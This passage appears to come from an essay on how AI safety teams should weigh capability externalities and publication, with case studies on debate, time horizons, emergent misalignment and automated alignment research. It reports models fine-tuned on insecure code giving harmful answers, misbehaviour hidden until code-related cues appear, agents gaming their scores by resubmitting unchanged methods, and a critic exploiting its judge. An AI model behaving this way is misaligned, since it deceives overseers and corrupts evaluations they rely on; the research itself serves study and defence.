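Neither of them estimated the size of the effect. Christiano guessed that acceleration does ten times as much harm as equal safety progress does good. If he is right, a graph that brings powerful AI a week closer has to do as much good as ten weeks of the whole field's safety work to compensate, which is a lot for one graph. But if the graph led a government to slow development by a week, that would cancel the harm.

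The strict rule doesn't clearly allow or forbid these experiments. Testing a model doesn't make it more capable, so comparing the model before and after the test would show no externality. But question 12 of the x-risk sheet also covers work that makes general capabilities easier to improve, and a public ranking of models on long software tasks might do that.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to much broader misbehaviour.

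A few months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also found a possible remedy, as further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misbehaviour in their tests. A pattern of activity inside the model, which they linked to a "toxic persona", sometimes revealed the problem before ordinary tests did.

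Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a little extra training can hide the problem without solving it, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it was solved. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each. Some of the prompts also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as a programmer might.

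| Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Python format, 20% insecure code in training | Python format, 90% insecure code in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures for ordinary prompts cover every mixture up to 90% insecure code. In another experiment, the team trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. Those models could pass the standard test but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

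These results are relevant to whether passing a standard test is enough reason for a company to release a fine-tuned model, and to inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models became more misaligned as they learned reward hacking, but models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned it. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could still trigger misbehaviour, though less often when training used the model's own outputs or included its reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, so a developer would want to know about these triggers.

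The strict rule allows all this work, because making a model misbehave doesn't make it more capable. Case-by-case weighing allows it too, since X multiplies an acceleration close to zero. The main danger is that someone could follow the published method to corrupt a model deliberately. None of the policies on choosing projects covers that danger, so a team has to deal with it separately or when deciding what to release.

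### AI agents that do alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a way to test solutions to ten safety problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and five worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, a monitor checked its code, and a small open model trained for about half an hour on one chip. The agents then saw the model's scores and tried again.

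A method's main score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The team took the geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that failed on one couldn't make up for it on the others. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

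The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result while the people could not, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cost less. Each used about $4 of model time per hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. One researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

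This informs a developer's decision about how much alignment work to hand to AI agents. A smaller experiment was more directly relevant to that decision. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had been optimising its score on that audit, so the result doesn't show that the model was almost as safe as the released one in general. The team also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

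In the study, the team rejected a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but they set no limit on improvements. To follow the strict rule, they would also need to reject methods that made the model clearly better on those tests.

Even that wouldn't address the larger externality, the system that searches for methods. The team published its code, and someone could replace the safety benchmarks with reasoning tests and use the agents to look for capability gains. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities in some settings, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. The same design might therefore do more for capabilities than for safety.

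Under the strict rule, a team would reject the project, since the list of general capabilities includes both doing research and recursive self-improvement. A team weighing the project would need to know how much the system speeds up safety research and capabilities research. If it produced an extra year of safety progress over the next year, then on Christiano's guess about delay, the project would break even if it also produced an extra 1.2 months of capabilities progress. The experiment doesn't measure either speedup, and it covers only safety problems for which good tests already exist.

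### The verdicts side by side

| Research | Strict rule | Case-by-case weighing | Capabilities correlation | Restricted publication | Nondisclosure by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training | Reject, because reasoning improves | Accept unless X is high | A benchmark of judging skill would probably fail | Publish the results and perhaps delay the training details | Other developers may keep using judges that models can fool |
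| Time horizons | Unclear | Depends on how much the publicity speeds up AI | Fails as a safety benchmark, but exempt as a diagnostic | Publish the scores and keep test tasks private | Governments lose the evidence meant for them |
| Emergent misalignment | Accept | Accept | Says little, because ordinary models rarely fail | Warn affected companies, then publish | Other developers keep trusting a weak test |
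| Automated alignment research | Reject, because the system could search for capability gains | Depends on which research it speeds up more | Unnecessary if the team measures each method's effect on capability | Publish the safety methods and limit access to the search system | Outsiders can't check whether the agents are reliable |

Ren and colleagues' correlation test gives its oddest result when applied to time horizons. In METR's study, models that succeeded on one task tended to succeed on others, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so ranking models by time horizon should give much the same order as ranking them by general capability. Under the test, time horizon would therefore be a poor safety benchmark, which is correct, since a longer horizon doesn't make a model safer. But a regulator who wants to know what a model can do needs a measure that tracks capability, and would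 have reason to distrust one that correlated only weakly with it.

Ren and colleagues' exemption for diagnostic benchmarks avoids this mistake, but it depends on how people use the benchmark results. A regulator might use a time horizon to decide when to require stricter safeguards, while a developer might use the same figure as a goal for its next model. A correlation doesn't show how the result will be used, so someone has to ask who will read it and what they will do with it.

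Debate has a similar problem. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the three pairings that benefited were also the most capable, so scores on a benchmark of how well models judge debates would probably correlate with capability. The Google DeepMind experiment avoids this because it compares the same model trained with and without a critic.

The strict rule also allows researchers to make a model malicious but not to train it with a better judge. Because the rule considers only capabilities, a project that passes may still be harmful. The rule also doesn't account for how much a developer needs the answer from a project it rejects, and of these four kinds of research, debate training and automated alignment research are the most directly relevant to how companies will train their next models.

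### What secrecy costs when the decision lies elsewhere

MIRI could keep its theoretical work private and still use it, because its own researchers were the main people who needed it. Betley's team, by contrast, worked outside OpenAI but found emergent misalignment in OpenAI's model. If the team had kept the result private, OpenAI would have had no reason to look for the internal warning sign or test a remedy, and the later team would have had no remedy to criticize.

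The loss from secrecy grows with the number of people facing the same decision. If six companies offer fine-tuning and one discovers that its standard test misses hidden misbehaviour, keeping the result secret leaves the other five using the faulty test and regulators unaware of the flaw. Secrecy would prevent little harm, since this research hardly advances capabilities.

An embargo on time horizons would mainly hurt governments and the public, since leading companies can run similar tests on their own models. Keeping the tasks private makes more sense, because it stops developers from training on them but still lets everyone see the scores.

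An organisation could instead brief officials on the result in private, but then other researchers couldn't point out its weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used METR's public data to recalculate the trend and fit alternative models. It found that the time a person needs for a task predicts fairly well how hard the task is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The result also depends on whose time is measured. In METR's study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same software problems, so an official who heard only about "month-long tasks" might misjudge which kind of worker would need a month.

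Critics have also corrected the usual account of emergent misalignment, which attributes it to harmful training data. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences produced misaligned replies in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%), close to rates other teams have reported after training on harmful data. An official who had heard only about the harmful-data results might have required companies to remove malicious training data and assumed that harmless data was safe.

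Even partial secrecy can leave a disagreement unresolved. Kenton and colleagues used private questions and a private training algorithm. A similar study by Wells and colleagues found that training made the model more accurate, but also that the critic learned to exploit the judge. Kenton's team suspects the results differ because Wells's study used easier questions and limited the model's reasoning. Outsiders can try debate on their own models, but they can't test that explanation by rerunning Kenton's experiment with one feature changed at a time.

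Nondisclosure by default allows exceptions, so an organisation could approve the release of each result that outsiders need. But for a group like METR, which tests models largely to inform others, nearly every result would need an exception. It would be simpler to publish results by default and withhold only a short list of things, such as test questions and companies' confidential data.

### Building a stronger model in order to study it

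The hardest case is a safety team that considers building a more capable model because it thinks it can't study a danger without one. The strict rule forbids building it. Christiano, who was otherwise willing to accept research that advances capabilities as a side effect, was also inclined to wait. In his exchange with Hendrycks, he said researchers should work on problems that current models show, find ways to detect new problems sooner, and prepare experiments to run when stronger models become available.

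He gave two reasons for treating this differently from ordinary safety research. First, building a stronger model advances capabilities on purpose, so the effect is larger than a side effect. Second, much of the research a new model makes possible consists of easy early discoveries that someone can make just as well later, and he thought people overvalue being first to make them. Waiting for a stronger model only postpones these discoveries, while avoiding a topic such as robustness indefinitely prevents them. He didn't consider the argument conclusive, but he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies unpersuasive.

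In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued instead that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, including debate, work only with large models. Safety researchers confined to weaker models might therefore solve the wrong problems. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of speeding up dangerous technology, but it didn't want the most careful researchers to be stuck far behind everyone else.

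The history of research on debate supports both sides. According to Kenton and colleagues, earlier research found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Stronger models later gave better results, so Anthropic was right that some methods need them. But those models would probably have arrived anyway, and researchers could then use them to study debate, as Christiano recommended.

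None of these four kinds of research required anyone to build a stronger model for the purpose. Google DeepMind trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, METR tested models that companies had already made, and the work on emergent misalignment used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues mostly trained small open models. They needed Anthropic's cooperation to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic was developing that model anyway. These studies needed access to strong models, which a company can grant without building its next model sooner.

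By 2026, Anthropic was also emphasising another reason to use frontier models. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes such models as already helping to develop their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. The experiments with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 test this. If safety research relies on AI agents, a safety team using last year's agents may fall behind capabilities teams. That is a good argument for giving safety teams the best available models, but a weaker one for creating better models sooner, since capabilities teams would get them too.

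A rough calculation shows how hard it is to justify building. Suppose a company trains a model six months before anyone else would have, and this lets a fifth of all safety research start six months earlier. Even if that research could never have made up the delay, the gain would be 1.2 months of the field's progress. On Christiano's guess about delay, which implies a factor of ten, the gain outweighs the harm only if the company brings dangerous AI less than four days closer. With a factor of one, the limit would be 1.2 months. The fifth and the six months are invented, but a company making this argument should supply its own figures.

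The answer also depends on how the model compares with what rivals have. A company can train and study a model no better than those already on sale without adding much to the race, but training the best model in the world gives rivals a level of performance to match, even if the method stays secret. Anthropic reduced this effect in 2022 by holding back its first assistant. Keeping a model private would achieve less today, because the company can still use it for its own capabilities research.

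### Which policies can be combined

The strict rule and case-by-case weighing conflict on debate training, but a team could combine them by using the strict rule by default and weighing only the exceptions. To qualify a project as an exception, the team might have to name the person who will use the result, the decision it could change, and the finding that would change that decision. Debate training could meet this test, but a general plan to make safety easier by improving models' reasoning probably couldn't.

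Teams can measure capabilities under either policy. Under the strict rule, a team would measure them before and after the project to see whether it had stayed within the limit. Under case-by-case weighing, the same measurements would replace part of the team's forecast. A capabilities correlation is also useful when the team's claim of success rests on a safety benchmark.

Release policies affect the choice of project because they change how much of the safety gain and the acceleration actually occurs. If g is the share of the safety gain that remains under a release plan, and f is the share of the acceleration, then Christiano's formula becomes:

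value = g × safety progress − X × f × acceleration

The table applies this to his project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The percentages are made up.

| Who gets the result | Safety gain kept (g) | Acceleration kept (f) | Value if X = 5 | Value if X = 9 | Value if X = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Trusted safety researchers | 90% | 60% | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
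| Nobody outside | 30% | 50% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

At X = 12, the project is worth doing only if the team shares the result selectively. Publishing it in full does too much harm, and keeping it private loses most of the benefit while the organisation still uses the capability gain. A team that approves such a project should therefore settle the release plan before starting, and reconsider the project if the plan changes. When governments or many companies need the result, sharing it only with trusted researchers would preserve much less than 90% of the safety gain, and full publication could again be the better choice.

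The strict rule and nondisclosure by default work poorly together. If a team does only work with minimal externalities, keeping the results private usually prevents little harm and still deprives others of them. The main exception is research like the work on induction heads, which looks harmless at first but later gives someone an idea for a better model.

An organisation can also treat parts of the same project differently. Anthropic described this kind of split in its 2023 statement, saying that it shared safety research but generally didn't publish its work on capabilities. For automated alignment research, a company could publish the training methods its agents found, the test results and the rate of cheating, but share the system that searches for methods only with selected safety groups. Outsiders could then test whether the methods work, but only those groups could check how the agents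 found them.
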